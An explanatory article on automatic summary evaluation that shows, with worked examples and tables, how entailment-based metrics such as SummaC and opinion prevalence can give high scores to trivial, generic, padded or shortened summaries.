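# How summary metrics based on entailment reward trivial and generic statements, and how ROUGE compares

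## What a summary metric is and what it is checked against

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to turn a long text or a set of texts, called the source, into a short one, called the summary. A summary metric is a program that takes in a summary and returns a number meant to measure its quality. Researchers treat human judgement as more reliable, but people are slow and cost money, so most comparisons between summarization systems rely on metrics. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists three other uses for metrics: filtering bad examples out of training data, picking the best of several candidate summaries, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce whatever scores well. A flaw in a metric can therefore cause flaws in the summarization systems themselves.

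Some metrics compare the summary with a reference summary that a person has written for the same source. ROUGE, the best known of these, counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share. Reference-free metrics need only the source, and many of them check whether it supports each sentence of the summary. They are appealing because nobody has to write references, and for some kinds of source it is doubtful that anybody could write good ones.

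### Summarizing hundreds of reviews

In opinion summarization, for example, the source is a large set of customer reviews of one hotel or product, and the summary should report what the reviewers thought. Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2024) write in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* that a good summary should reflect the balance of opinion, including common views and omitting stray details, and should help a reader choose between hotels.

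Systems summarize reviews in two ways. An extractive system copies representative sentences out of the reviews. A reader can trace every sentence to its source, but the summary tends to be disjointed and full of details specific to one guest. An abstractive system writes new sentences, which read better but may contain claims that no reviewer made.

*Extractive Opinion Summarization in Quantized Transformer Spaces* (Angelidis et al., 2020) introduced SPACE, the standard test collection for hotels. It covers 50 hotels with 100 TripAdvisor reviews each. Reading 100 reviews and then writing a summary was too much to ask of one person, so the work was done in stages. Five people read each review and marked the informative sentences, under instructions to avoid overly general ones such as "Loved the hotel". Three writers then each condensed the sentences marked by at least four people, a median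 of 83 per hotel, into an overview of up to 100 words. Including summaries of six separate aspects, such as location and food, SPACE has 1,050 reference summaries.

The markers did not agree very well about which sentences mattered. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the paper, agreement is usually even lower when summarizing news articles. Still, a reference summary of 100 reviews is only one defensible selection among many, so a metric that doesn't need one has an advantage.

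### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true when the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognizing this relation. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives three possible answers probabilities that sum to 1. For example, the premise might be a sentence from a review, "We liked the clean rooms."

- Entailment: "The rooms were clean." If the reviewer is right, this is true.
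- Neutral: "The hotel room was clean and bright." Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, gave this pair to human judges as a warning, because the rooms may have been clean but very dark.
- Contradiction: "The rooms were filthy." Both cannot be true of the same rooms.

For the clean rooms, a good model might return 0.97 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. An entailment-based metric uses the source as the premise and the summary, usually sentence by sentence, as the hypothesis, and builds its score from the entailment probabilities. The source supports any statement it entails, but a statement can be true without that support. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, call a summary that adds a correct fact from outside the source accurate but inconsistent.

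NLI models learn entailment from examples that people have written. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the largest collections, with 570,152 sentence pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answer for "definitely true" was "There are animals outdoors", which replaces the dogs with animals and the field with the outdoors, and omits the running.

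Metrics based on entailment reward generic statements because entailment runs from the specific to the general. A supported statement stays supported when detail is removed, and at least as many sources would support the vaguer version. For example, almost any hotel review supports "The hotel had rooms," but only a review that mentions the balcony can support "The balcony faced the sea." An NLI model is therefore correct to give the vaguer sentence a higher probability, so a better model would not fix the problem.

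### Precision and recall

Two questions about the content of a summary are easy to run together. Does the source support what is in it? And does it contain what matters? Precision answers one and recall the other:

precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = important facts that the summary covers ÷ all important facts

Suppose a hotel's reviews repeatedly mention five points: friendly staff, beach access, thin walls, small rooms and a poor breakfast. One summary says only, "The hotel has access to the beach." Its precision is 1 out of 1 and its recall is 1 out of 5. A fuller summary covers four of the five points and adds free parking, which no reviewer mentioned. Its precision and recall are both 4 out of 5. A score for support measures only precision, so it ranks the one-line summary higher, 1.0 to 0.8. F1, the harmonic mean usually used to combine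 precision and recall, reverses the order, with 0.33 for the one-line summary and 0.8 for the fuller one.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found the same reversal among current language models. The models had to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data, a task where one can list every fact a good explanation should contain. Of six models answering in Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and ranked last on F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

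Such complete lists are rare, and precision doesn't need one, which largely explains why so many metrics measure only precision. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a substitute for open-ended questions. They retrieve documents on the question, extract individual facts, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience. The resulting recall score is only an estimate, because it depends on what the search finds and how the model rates it, but it is better than not measuring recall at all.

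Human annotators can supply the list instead. *FineSurE* (2024) and *UniSumEval* (2024) both evaluate summaries on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In *UniSumEval*, faithfulness is the share of summary sentences that are factually correct, completeness is the share of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that match a key fact. A summary that states only one obvious truth would get full marks for faithfulness and zero for the other two.

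### What the human raters rate

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same summaries. The most widely used ratings come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected summaries of 100 news articles from each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes these ratings as a key reference for validating language models as judges.

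Consistency is factual agreement with the source, and a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. Relevance is the selection of important content, and raters were told to mark down redundancy and excess information. Coherence is whether the summary as a whole builds from sentence to sentence instead of just heaping up information. Fluency is the grammar, formatting and readability of individual sentences.

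By this definition, consistency is support as judged by people. It has the same blind spot, since a trivial summary that the source supports deserves a 5. Relevance is the dimension on which raters can penalize omissions or padding. A metric's close agreement with consistency ratings is therefore no evidence that it can tell an informative summary from an uninformative one. The experts' scores for the extractive systems show how much the dimensions can differ. These systems averaged between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency, because copying sentences all but guarantees support, but between 3.22 and 4.16 for coherence.

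The definition was a little less clear in practice. Dai and colleagues note that raters judging consistency were also told to consider whether the summary reproduced "all facts accurately", which a conscientious rater could take as a request to check for omissions.

The human ratings are also open to doubt. On a standard coefficient of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts initially reached only 0.41. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, this time seeing each other's scores, and reached 0.71. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between the experts and the crowd workers was close to zero. A claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement" therefore means little unless it specifies who the raters were and which dimension they rated.

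### Two levels of correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for the same order. A common choice is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. (Ties need a small correction.)

The correlation can be calculated at two levels, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, connect with two uses of a metric. System-level correlation, which is relevant to whether one system is better than another, is found by averaging each system's scores over all the sources and then correlating the averages. Summary-level correlation, which is relevant to whether one summary of a given source is better than another, is found by correlating the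 scores separately for each source and then averaging the coefficients.

The two can differ greatly. In the invented example below, three systems each summarize the reviews of three hotels. Each cell gives the human rating followed by the metric's score.

| | System A | System B | System C | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel 1 | 5 / 1.0 | 4 / 0.6 | 3 / 0.2 | 1 |
| Hotel 2 | 4 / 0.6 | 3 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.7 | −0.33 |
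| Hotel 3 | 3 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.7 | 1 / 0.6 | −0.33 |
| Average | 4 / 0.7 | 3 / 0.6 | 2 / 0.5 | 1 |

The humans prefer A to B and B to C at every hotel. The metric's average scores give the same ranking, so the system-level correlation is 1. At hotels 2 and 3, though, the metric ranks two of the three pairs wrongly, and its top score goes once to the worst summary and once to the middle one. The summary-level correlation is the mean of 1, −0.33 and −0.33, or 0.11. Hotel 1 determines the ranking of the averages because the metric's scores there are far apart. Without hotel 1, the averages for A, B and C become 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the reverse of the human ranking.

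Real collections show a milder form of this. On the SummEval ratings, *References Matter* (2025) found that correlation was generally higher at the system level than on individual summaries. One benign reason is that a metric's random errors cancel out over many sources, so a metric that judges single summaries badly may still rank systems correctly. But a system-level correlation also has only one data point per system, and SummEval has just 16 systems. With three systems, there are only six possible orders, so random scores would match the human ranking one time in six.

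The choice of systems to compare also matters. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) observe in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that the usual collections mix weak systems with strong ones. A metric gets credit each time it correctly ranks a strong system above a weak one, which is easy, but researchers mostly use metrics to compare a new system with a slightly older one of nearly the same quality.

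A more basic limit is that a correlation covers only the summaries in the sample, and the systems in these samples were all built to summarize. None of them produced the same uninformative sentence for every article, so a metric could give such a sentence its highest score without lowering its correlation.

### Four kinds of uninformative statement

A trivial statement follows from the kind of thing being described. Hosking and colleagues give the example "The hotel was a building". Readers know this is true before reading any reviews, and no review could make them doubt it.

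"The rooms are clean and comfortable", another of their examples, is a generic statement. It could be false, and a guest with a dirty room would deny it. In a summary of one hotel, it may even be the most popular opinion. Its defect shows only in comparison with other hotels, because it fits most of them too and so doesn't help a reader choose.

A sentence in a summary is redundant if an earlier sentence entails it. For example, "The staff were friendly" is a reasonable sentence to include, but it is redundant if it comes after a sentence describing the staff as friendly and helpful.

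Content-free sentences give no information about the subject. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) uses the phrase "the document discusses", which stops before naming a topic. The phrase makes no claim, so a source can neither entail nor contradict it, but an NLI model still returns three probabilities for it.

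## SummaC and the summary "The hotel was a building"

Hosking and colleagues used the trivial sentence "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel in SPACE. SummaC, an entailment-based metric that Laban and colleagues published in 2021, scored it at 99.9%, even though the sentence would fit nearly any hotel. The score follows from what SummaC computes rather than from a bug, and Laban and colleagues had good reasons for designing SummaC that way.

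### Why NLI models failed on whole documents

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models went badly. Laban and colleagues cite one in which choosing among candidate summaries by NLI score increased consistency errors, and another in which an NLI model classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

SummaC attributes the failures of NLI models to a mismatch in length. These models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but the source of a summary is a whole article. In pilot experiments, the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

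In an example from Laban and colleagues, the source is four sentences about Mars: scientists are looking for landing sites, one candidate called Arcadia Planitia has strange winding features, the shapes could be signs of glaciers, and the area lies in the northern lowlands. The summary mentions the strange shapes and the possible glaciers, then adds, "This makes Arcadia Planitia ideal for future missions." Nothing in the source supports that last sentence, but an NLI model given the whole source and the whole summary returned an entailment probability of 0.91. When the model was given one source sentence and one summary sentence at a time, it found no support for the last sentence.

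### The pair matrix, the maximum and the mean

SummaC therefore runs the NLI model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. The entailment probabilities form a table, the pair matrix:

| | Summary 1: strange shapes | Summary 2: possible glaciers | Summary 3: ideal for missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1: landing sites | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source 2: strange features | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
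| Source 3: signs of glaciers | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source 4: northern lowlands | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS, needs no training beyond that of the NLI model (ZS stands for "zero-shot"). It takes the maximum of each column, on the reasoning that one supporting source sentence is enough. It then averages the maxima:

score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67

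Deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the score to 0.985, as it should. But keeping it and appending "Mars is a planet", which the source supports at 0.99, also raises the score, to (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04 + 0.99) ÷ 4 = 0.75, even though the error is still there. Any added sentence with more support than the current average raises the score, and eight sentences supported at 0.99 would take it above 0.90. Ramprasad and Wallace later inflated the scores of real factuality metrics by appending phrases in much the same way.

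Using the minimum sentence score instead of the mean would stop padding from raising the summary's score, which would stay at 0.04 as long as the third sentence scored 0.04. Laban and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on their benchmark fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because the NLI model can give a good summary a low score by misjudging one sentence. A minimum also wouldn't change the score of "The hotel was a building", because the minimum, mean and maximum over summary sentences are the same when a summary has only one sentence.

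### Histograms in place of the maximum

Laban and colleagues recognized a weakness in the other step. They describe SummaC-ZS as "highly sensitive to extrema" because one extreme probability in a column can decide a sentence's score. SummaC-Conv, the version they recommend, uses the whole column.

SummaC-Conv first sorts the probabilities in each column into bins. With five bins of width 0.2, the first summary sentence's probabilities of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 become the histogram [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], with two in the lowest bin, one in the middle and one at the top. The unsupported sentence becomes [4, 0, 0, 0, 0]. A convolution, which here amounts to one weight per bin, then multiplies each count by its bin's weight and adds the results to give one number per sentence. The final score again averages over the summary sentences, so padding can still reduce an error's effect on the score.

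The published version has 50 bins. Its weights are learned from 10,000 examples in FactCC, a collection of synthetic summaries made by rules such as paraphrase and negation, with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent ones. Training on those labels cannot produce a penalty for obvious sentences, because an obvious sentence is consistent. It may even produce a reward for them. If the top bins have positive weights, as one would expect, a statement that hundreds of source sentences entail will score higher than a statement that only one entails.

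### What the benchmark tested

To test both versions, Laban and colleagues gathered six existing datasets of news summaries that people had checked for errors. They reduced every annotation to one of two labels, consistent or inconsistent, and measured balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a metric passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags. Averaging the two shares matters because the datasets are lopsided. In SummEval, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a program that approved everything would be right 90.6% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

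QuestEval, the best earlier method in the comparison, generates questions from both the source and the summary and checks whether the answers match.

| Dataset | Labelled consistent | QuestEval | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 49.8% | 62.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 10.2% | 62.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 6.6% | 70.3 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 85.0% | 66.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
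| SummEval | 90.6% | 72.5 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 33.2% | 82.1 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| Average | | 69.4 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

SummaC-Conv averages 74.4%, a real advance of five points over QuestEval, but it still gets about a quarter of the cases wrong. Its scores also vary widely between datasets. It does best on FactCC, whose synthetic portion supplied its training data, and worst on Polytope, where QuestEval clearly beats it.

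The benchmark results also qualify the original diagnosis, because the failure on whole documents was partly due to particular NLI models. With an NLI model trained only on MNLI, a standard general-purpose collection, SummaC-ZS improved from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. When the training data also included VitaminC, a collection made for fact verification, it scored 72.1% on both. This stronger model did slightly better, at 73.1%, when it compared each summary sentence with the whole article, which involves no maximum over source sentences.

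None of this tested whether SummaC can tell a useful summary from a useless one. The SummEval raters had also scored relevance, which could have helped test this. But Laban and colleagues wanted an error detector, so they kept only the consistency ratings and labelled a summary consistent if every annotator had given it a 5. An accurate but uninformative summary would have counted as consistent, and a metric that classified it that way would have been scored as correct.

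### The same score on real summaries

*Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (2023), by the same three researchers, used SummaC to evaluate real summaries a year before they tried "The hotel was a building". The paper introduced Hercules, a system that groups review sentences by meaning and writes one summary sentence for each group it selects. For a SPACE hotel, it selects five generic groups, which are the most common, and five specific groups, which are common for that hotel but rare for others. The table below gives SummaC scores for several kinds of summary, measured against the hotel's reviews. The top row is from the later experiment, so it is comparable with the others only if the settings were the same.

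| Summary | SummaC score on SPACE |
|---|---|
| "The hotel was a building", for every hotel | 99.9 |
| Hercules, generic groups only | 95.3 |
| Hercules | 92.0 |
| QT (copies sentences that express popular opinions) | 90.8 |
| Hercules, specific groups only | 80.8 |
| Reference summaries | 58.9 |
| One review chosen at random | 50.0 |
| InstructGPT (an early OpenAI language model) | 49.7 |

The reference summaries score 33 points below Hercules. The people who wrote them for SPACE worked from sentences that at least four of five readers had marked in the reviews, so the gap can't be explained by the writers straying from the reviews. The references in AmaSum, the paper's other dataset, may stray, because they come from professional review sites.

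A better explanation is that people put several facts into one sentence. One sentence in a SPACE reference for a hotel in Paris describes the staff as friendly, fluent in English and helpful with transport and restaurants. Perhaps no guest wrote all of that in one sentence, and SummaC compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. Laban and colleagues had foreseen this problem with fused sentences. Hercules's summary of the same hotel includes the sentence "Breakfast was good" and, two sentences later, a statement that breakfast was fine.

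Hercules's SummaC score rose by 3.3 points without the specific groups, the half of the summary most likely to help a reader choose between hotels, and fell by 11.2 without the generic groups. On AmaSum, however, using only generic groups lowered the score by 14.8 points, so a more generic system won't necessarily score higher on every dataset.

Hercules and InstructGPT differed much less in human ratings than in SummaC scores. On a scale of preference for informativeness, covering both hotels and products, crowdworkers put Hercules at 1.4, InstructGPT at 0.2 and the reference summaries at 29.2. The judges could see a reference summary, which surely favoured the references, but that cannot explain why two systems 42 points apart on SummaC were almost level in the human ratings.

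In 2023, Hosking and colleagues took Hercules's high SummaC scores to mean that its summaries best represented the information in the reviews. In their 2024 paper, they describe Hercules as prone to "frequent hallucination and generic output" and no longer use SummaC to compare systems.

### Which version of SummaC?

Hosking and colleagues report the 99.9% in a single sentence and call the metric "SummaC" without specifying the version. The instructions that Hosking, Tang and Lapata published with their code don't specify it either. If the settings stayed the same, the 2023 scores rule out at least one possibility.

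Every sentence in the randomly chosen review also appears in the source, so the pair matrix includes a comparison of each sentence with itself. A competent NLI model gives such a pair a probability near 1. Under the published formula for SummaC-ZS, the review should therefore score close to 100, but it scored 50.0. The researchers cannot have applied that formula to all the reviews.

They may have used SummaC-Conv, in which a single exact match among hundreds of unrelated sentences may count for little. They may instead have used the SummaC-ZS code, which differs from the published method. RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, includes a copy of the SummaC code. By default, this code subtracts each summary sentence's highest contradiction probability from its highest entailment probability. It also reads only the first 100 sentences of the source.

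The example Laban and colleagues give with their code confirms the subtraction. It uses the same Mars passage, but SummaC-ZS scores the full summary at 0.582 and the version without the false sentence at 0.877, instead of 0.67 and 0.985. Those averages imply that the false sentence scored slightly below zero (3 × 0.582 − 2 × 0.877 = −0.008), which is possible for a difference between two probabilities but not for a single probability.

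Subtracting points for contradictions does little harm when the source is a news article, which seldom contradicts itself, but hotel guests often contradict one another. If one guest found the rooms filthy, a summary that calls them clean loses points even if 90 guests agree with it. "The hotel was a building" loses none, because no guest contradicts it.

The version remains unknown, but "The hotel was a building" has an advantage under each of these possibilities. Many review sentences support it, a hundred review sentences are probably enough to include one that does, and no guest disputes it.

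### Why a weaker statement never scores lower

The basic cause, as with any metric based on entailment, is that a supported statement stays supported when it loses detail. If the source entails a statement A, and A entails a weaker statement B, then the source also entails B.

Suppose the NLI model is perfect and returns 1 for entailment and 0 for anything else. Then B scores 1 whenever A does, and may score 1 even when A scores 0. So replacing a statement with a weaker one can raise the SummaC-ZS score but never lower it.

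For example, here are four statements about a hotel in Paris, each weaker than the one before:

- The hotel is one block from line 7 of the Metro.
- The hotel is close to the Metro.
- The hotel is close to public transport.
- The hotel is close to something.

If a guest mentions the short walk to line 7, all four statements score 1, so SummaC ranks the most useful no higher than the least useful. If the hotel is really near line 10, only the first statement scores 0. A system that might get the line wrong therefore does best to leave it out, and leaving out the Metro as well doesn't lower its score.

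Real NLI models return probabilities between 0 and 1, and they sometimes mistakenly rate B below A. A better model would make this error less often, so the metric would reward vagueness more reliably.

This process, taken nearly as far as it can go, produces "The hotel was a building". One review of the Hotel Saint Christophe, a Paris hotel in SPACE, contains the sentence "The hotel is a beautiful building and the location perfect". Removing the guest's opinions of the building and the location, both of which might have interested someone booking a room, leaves the summary that scored 99.9%.

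### Taking the maximum over hundreds of sentences

The argument so far assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes. When it does, taking the maximum adds another problem, because one mistaken match is enough to make a false statement look supported, and each extra source sentence is another chance for such a match.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a summary sentence has no support at all, that the NLI model wrongly finds entailment in one comparison in every 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. With n source sentences, the chance of at least one false match is

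1 − 0.999ⁿ

The news articles in the FactCC test set average about 33 sentences, which gives an unsupported statement about a 3% chance of getting through. SPACE has 100 reviews per hotel, with an average of 163 words each. At about 18 words per sentence, that is roughly 900 sentences, and the same error rate would let about 60% of unsupported statements through.

The assumption of independence makes the figure too high. Reviews of one hotel repeat one another, so a model that handles one sentence correctly will probably handle its near-duplicates correctly too. Reading only the first 100 sentences would also lower the chance to about 10%, but would ignore nearly nine-tenths of the reviews. The chance still rises with the number of sentences. Laban and colleagues tested SummaC only on news. Giving the NLI model all the reviews as a single premise would not avoid the need for the maximum,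 because the copy of the code in RL4LMs cuts its input off at 500 tokens, or word pieces, which is little more than two or three reviews.

False matches and weak statements are separate problems. "The hotel was a building" scores well even when the NLI model makes no mistakes, because the reviews support it. False matches can raise the scores of specific statements that are wrong, such as a claim that the hotel has a pool when it has none. A high SummaC score on a large set of reviews may therefore mean that a summary is accurate, that it is too vague to be wrong, or that it is wrong and the model mistakenly matched it to one of 900 sentences.

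Even when the model makes no mistakes, taking the maximum ignores how many guests made the same point. A complaint from one guest gets the same score as a complaint from 80, because one supporting sentence is enough. That is sensible for a news article, which needs to state a fact only once, but a summary of reviews is supposed to report what guests commonly thought.

### Is 99.9% the wrong answer?

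Laban and colleagues could fairly reply that SummaC worked as intended. They designed it to detect inconsistencies between a summary and its source, and "The hotel was a building" is consistent with every review in SPACE, so SummaC should not flag it. On this view, the mistake is treating a consistency score as a measure of quality.

This reply seems right for the one-sentence summary. But it means that researchers cannot rank summarization systems by SummaC alone, and they have come close to doing that. *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* treats SummaC as the primary metric for AmaSum, reasonably, because references written without seeing the reviews are a poor standard of comparison. The lack of good references made a reference-free metric attractive, but it also removed the best way to notice that the metric favoured empty sentences.

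The reply is less convincing for padded summaries. The Mars summary still contains its false claim after eight obvious sentences are added, and an error detector's score should reflect that claim regardless of the other sentences. SummaC-ZS would score the padded summary above 0.90, against 0.67 for a three-sentence summary with the same error. The benchmark was unlikely to expose this problem because its summaries usually have three sentences or fewer, which leaves few other sentences to offset an error.

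## Opinion prevalence and the summary "The rooms are clean and comfortable"

SummaC gives a sentence about a hotel the same score whether one guest agrees with it or 80 do. Malon objected to this in 2023 and pointed out that human evaluations had often worked the same way. In two earlier studies, raters could call a summary fully faithful if a single review supported it. One guest's story of a broken lift doesn't show what guests in general thought of the hotel, though it may well be true. Malon argued that an opinion summary should make statements that many reviews imply, and he proposed a metric, opinion prevalence, that counts those reviews.

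Counting also makes isolated mistakes much less harmful. Malon's NLI model takes one whole review at a time and classifies it as supporting the sentence or not, so each review counts once. A false match in one review out of 100 adds only one percentage point to the sentence's prevalence score, while under a metric that takes the maximum, that one match can be enough to give the sentence a high score.

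### The formula and its two masks

If the metric only counted the reviews that imply each sentence, a summary could score well by saying "It is a shoe", which every review of a basketball shoe implies, or by repeating the most popular opinion in every sentence. Malon therefore multiplies each sentence's count by two masks, each equal to 0 or 1.

Take m reviews, x₁ to xₘ, and a summary of n sentences, y₁ to yₙ. C(x, y) is 1 if the NLI model judges that text x implies text y, and 0 otherwise. The trivial sentence t is "I bought a …", with the product's name at the end. For the sentence in position k:

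τₖ = 1 − C(t, yₖ)

ρₖ = (1 − C(y₁, yₖ)) × (1 − C(y₂, yₖ)) × … × (1 − C(yₖ₋₁, yₖ))

prevalence = (1 ÷ mn) × Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

The inner sum counts the reviews that support sentence k. The triviality mask τₖ is 0 if buying the product is enough to imply the sentence. The redundancy mask ρₖ is 0 if any single earlier sentence in the summary implies it. Dividing by mn keeps the result between 0 and 1.

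Here is an invented example with eight reviews of a shoe:

| Summary sentence | Supporting reviews | τ | ρ | Reviews counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is light and comfortable." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "It is comfortable." | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "It is a shoe." | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the masks, the prevalence is 4 ÷ (8 × 3) = 0.17. Without them, it would be (4 + 4 + 8) ÷ 24 = 0.67. The masked sentences add nothing to the numerator but still count towards n, so deleting both would raise the score to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Padding a summary with such sentences therefore lowers prevalence, but it can raise a SummaC score. "The hotel was a building" would score 0 if the trivial sentence for hotels were something like "I stayed at a hotel".

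The redundancy mask misses some repetition because it depends on the order of the sentences. Suppose that six of the eight reviews call the shoe comfortable and that four of those also call it light. If the summary begins with "It is light and comfortable", the mask removes "It is comfortable", and the two sentences score 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. In the opposite order, the first sentence doesn't entail the second, so the mask removes neither and they score (6 + 4) ÷ 16 = 0.63, although the reader learns the same thing. A system that starts with its vaguest claims and adds detail later can therefore get credit twice for the same opinion.

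A more serious gap is that the triviality mask can let generic opinions through. Suppose seven of the eight reviewers of a shoe were satisfied, and the whole summary is "This is a good product". The sentence should pass the triviality mask, because buying a shoe doesn't imply that it is good. It also passes the redundancy mask, because no sentence comes before it. Its prevalence is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, although it would fit any product that people like. A summary of three specific points, each supported by half the reviews, would score only 0.5.

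### Prevalence on Amazon reviews

Malon measured prevalence on 32 Amazon products, each with eight reviews and three human-written summaries. He also made random extracts, drawing sentences from the reviews until each extract was about as long as a human summary. The existing systems he compared were the extractive system QT and three abstractive systems that predate today's large language models: COOP, CopyCat and RecurSum.

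| Summary | Prevalence | Supporting reviews per sentence, out of 8 | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy extract | 0.47 | 3.8 | 295 |
| Human summaries | 0.22–0.24 | 1.7–1.9 | 288–303 |
| QT | 0.20 | 1.6 | 264 |
| COOP | 0.20 | 1.6 | 201 |
| Random extracts | 0.18–0.19 | 1.4–1.5 | 284–299 |
| CopyCat | 0.18 | 1.4 | 158 |
| RecurSum | 0.18 | 1.4 | 195 |

The human summaries score only slightly higher than randomly selected review sentences. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human writers, because a sentence copied from a review is supported by at least that review. This gives it a score of at least 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125, unless a mask removes it or the NLI model misses the match. A newly written sentence has no guaranteed support. Most of a random extract's score may therefore come from sentences matching themselves.

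Malon built the greedy extract to find out how high prevalence could go. His algorithm counts the supporting reviews for every non-trivial sentence in the reviews. It then adds sentences in order, starting with the most supported and skipping any that an already chosen sentence implies, until the extract is about as long as a human summary. These extracts had an average prevalence of 0.47, twice the human level. Malon concluded that people achieve less than half the possible prevalence, and that systems that imitate human summaries will not get closer to reporting the most common opinions.

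That conclusion depends on what the greedy extracts contain. Malon judged the best ones to be neither trivial nor redundant, and some include useful details, such as that a deodorant doesn't irritate the skin. But they also contain a lot of general praise. One of the three highest-scoring extracts opens with "A real find!" and another with "Its a great poster!" The instructions for Malon's human judges help explain why such sentences score well. In one example, a mother praises a pair of tights without recommending them, and the instructions count her review as support for the statement that the tights are "definitely recommended". That reading is reasonable, but it means that almost every happy customer's review supports almost any general compliment.

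The threshold for support is also low. The NLI model outputs a probability of entailment, and Malon chose the cut-off that best matched human judgements, which was 0.04. A review can therefore count as support even when the model assigns entailment a very low probability. Malon took this to mean that people accept much weaker links than strict entailment.

The top greedy extract, for a camera handle, has five sentences and a prevalence of 0.80. With eight reviews, there are 40 pairs of a review and a sentence, so the model must have found support in 32 of them. The fourth sentence reads, "I am going to use it with a camera with an active stabilizer." If the sentences appear in the order the algorithm chose them, no later sentence has more support than an earlier one. The first three can account for at most 24 of the 32 pairs, which leaves at least eight for the last two, and at least four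 of those must belong to the fourth. Half of the reviewers probably did not share one buyer's plan to use a particular kind of camera.

Mistakes like this are especially likely in the greedy extracts because the same model chooses the sentences and scores them. If it mistakenly finds wide support for a sentence, the algorithm picks that sentence and the metric gives it a high score. So 0.47 probably overestimates what a summary could score without benefiting from such mistakes. Scoring the extracts with a different NLI model would give a fairer estimate.

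Malon compared the NLI model's yes-or-no decisions with human judgements, but not the final prevalence scores. He reasoned that if people cannot keep track of how many reviewers hold each opinion, their ratings are a poor test of a metric that counts them. His evidence supports the counting much better than it supports the masks or the averaging, and it does not show that readers prefer a summary with a prevalence of 0.47 to one with 0.22.

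### Fewer sentences, simpler sentences

Because prevalence is an average over sentences, cutting a sentence with below-average support raises the score. Suppose a summary of eight reviews has three sentences, none of them redundant, which are supported by seven, four and one of the reviews respectively. The prevalence is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. It rises to 11 ÷ 16 = 0.69 without the third sentence, and to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 if only the first remains.

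Malon states the general rule that if a summary's sentences run from most to least prevalent and none implies another, cutting from the end never lowers the score. The best summary by this measure is therefore a single sentence giving the most widely shared opinion that passes the triviality mask. Prevalence rewards a summary for including popular opinions but, like precision, does not penalize it for what it leaves out.

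Malon found that length did not explain his results. The abstractive systems wrote shorter summaries than people did and still scored lower, and he had matched the greedy extracts to human length. This reasonably defends the experiment but is less reassuring about future systems, because none of the existing ones was built to raise prevalence, and a system built to do so could stop after one sentence.

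Splitting a sentence can also raise the score without changing the content. Suppose that six of eight reviews call a shoe comfortable, five call it light and four say both. "It is light and comfortable" scores 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, but "It is light. It is comfortable." scores (5 + 6) ÷ 16 = 0.69.

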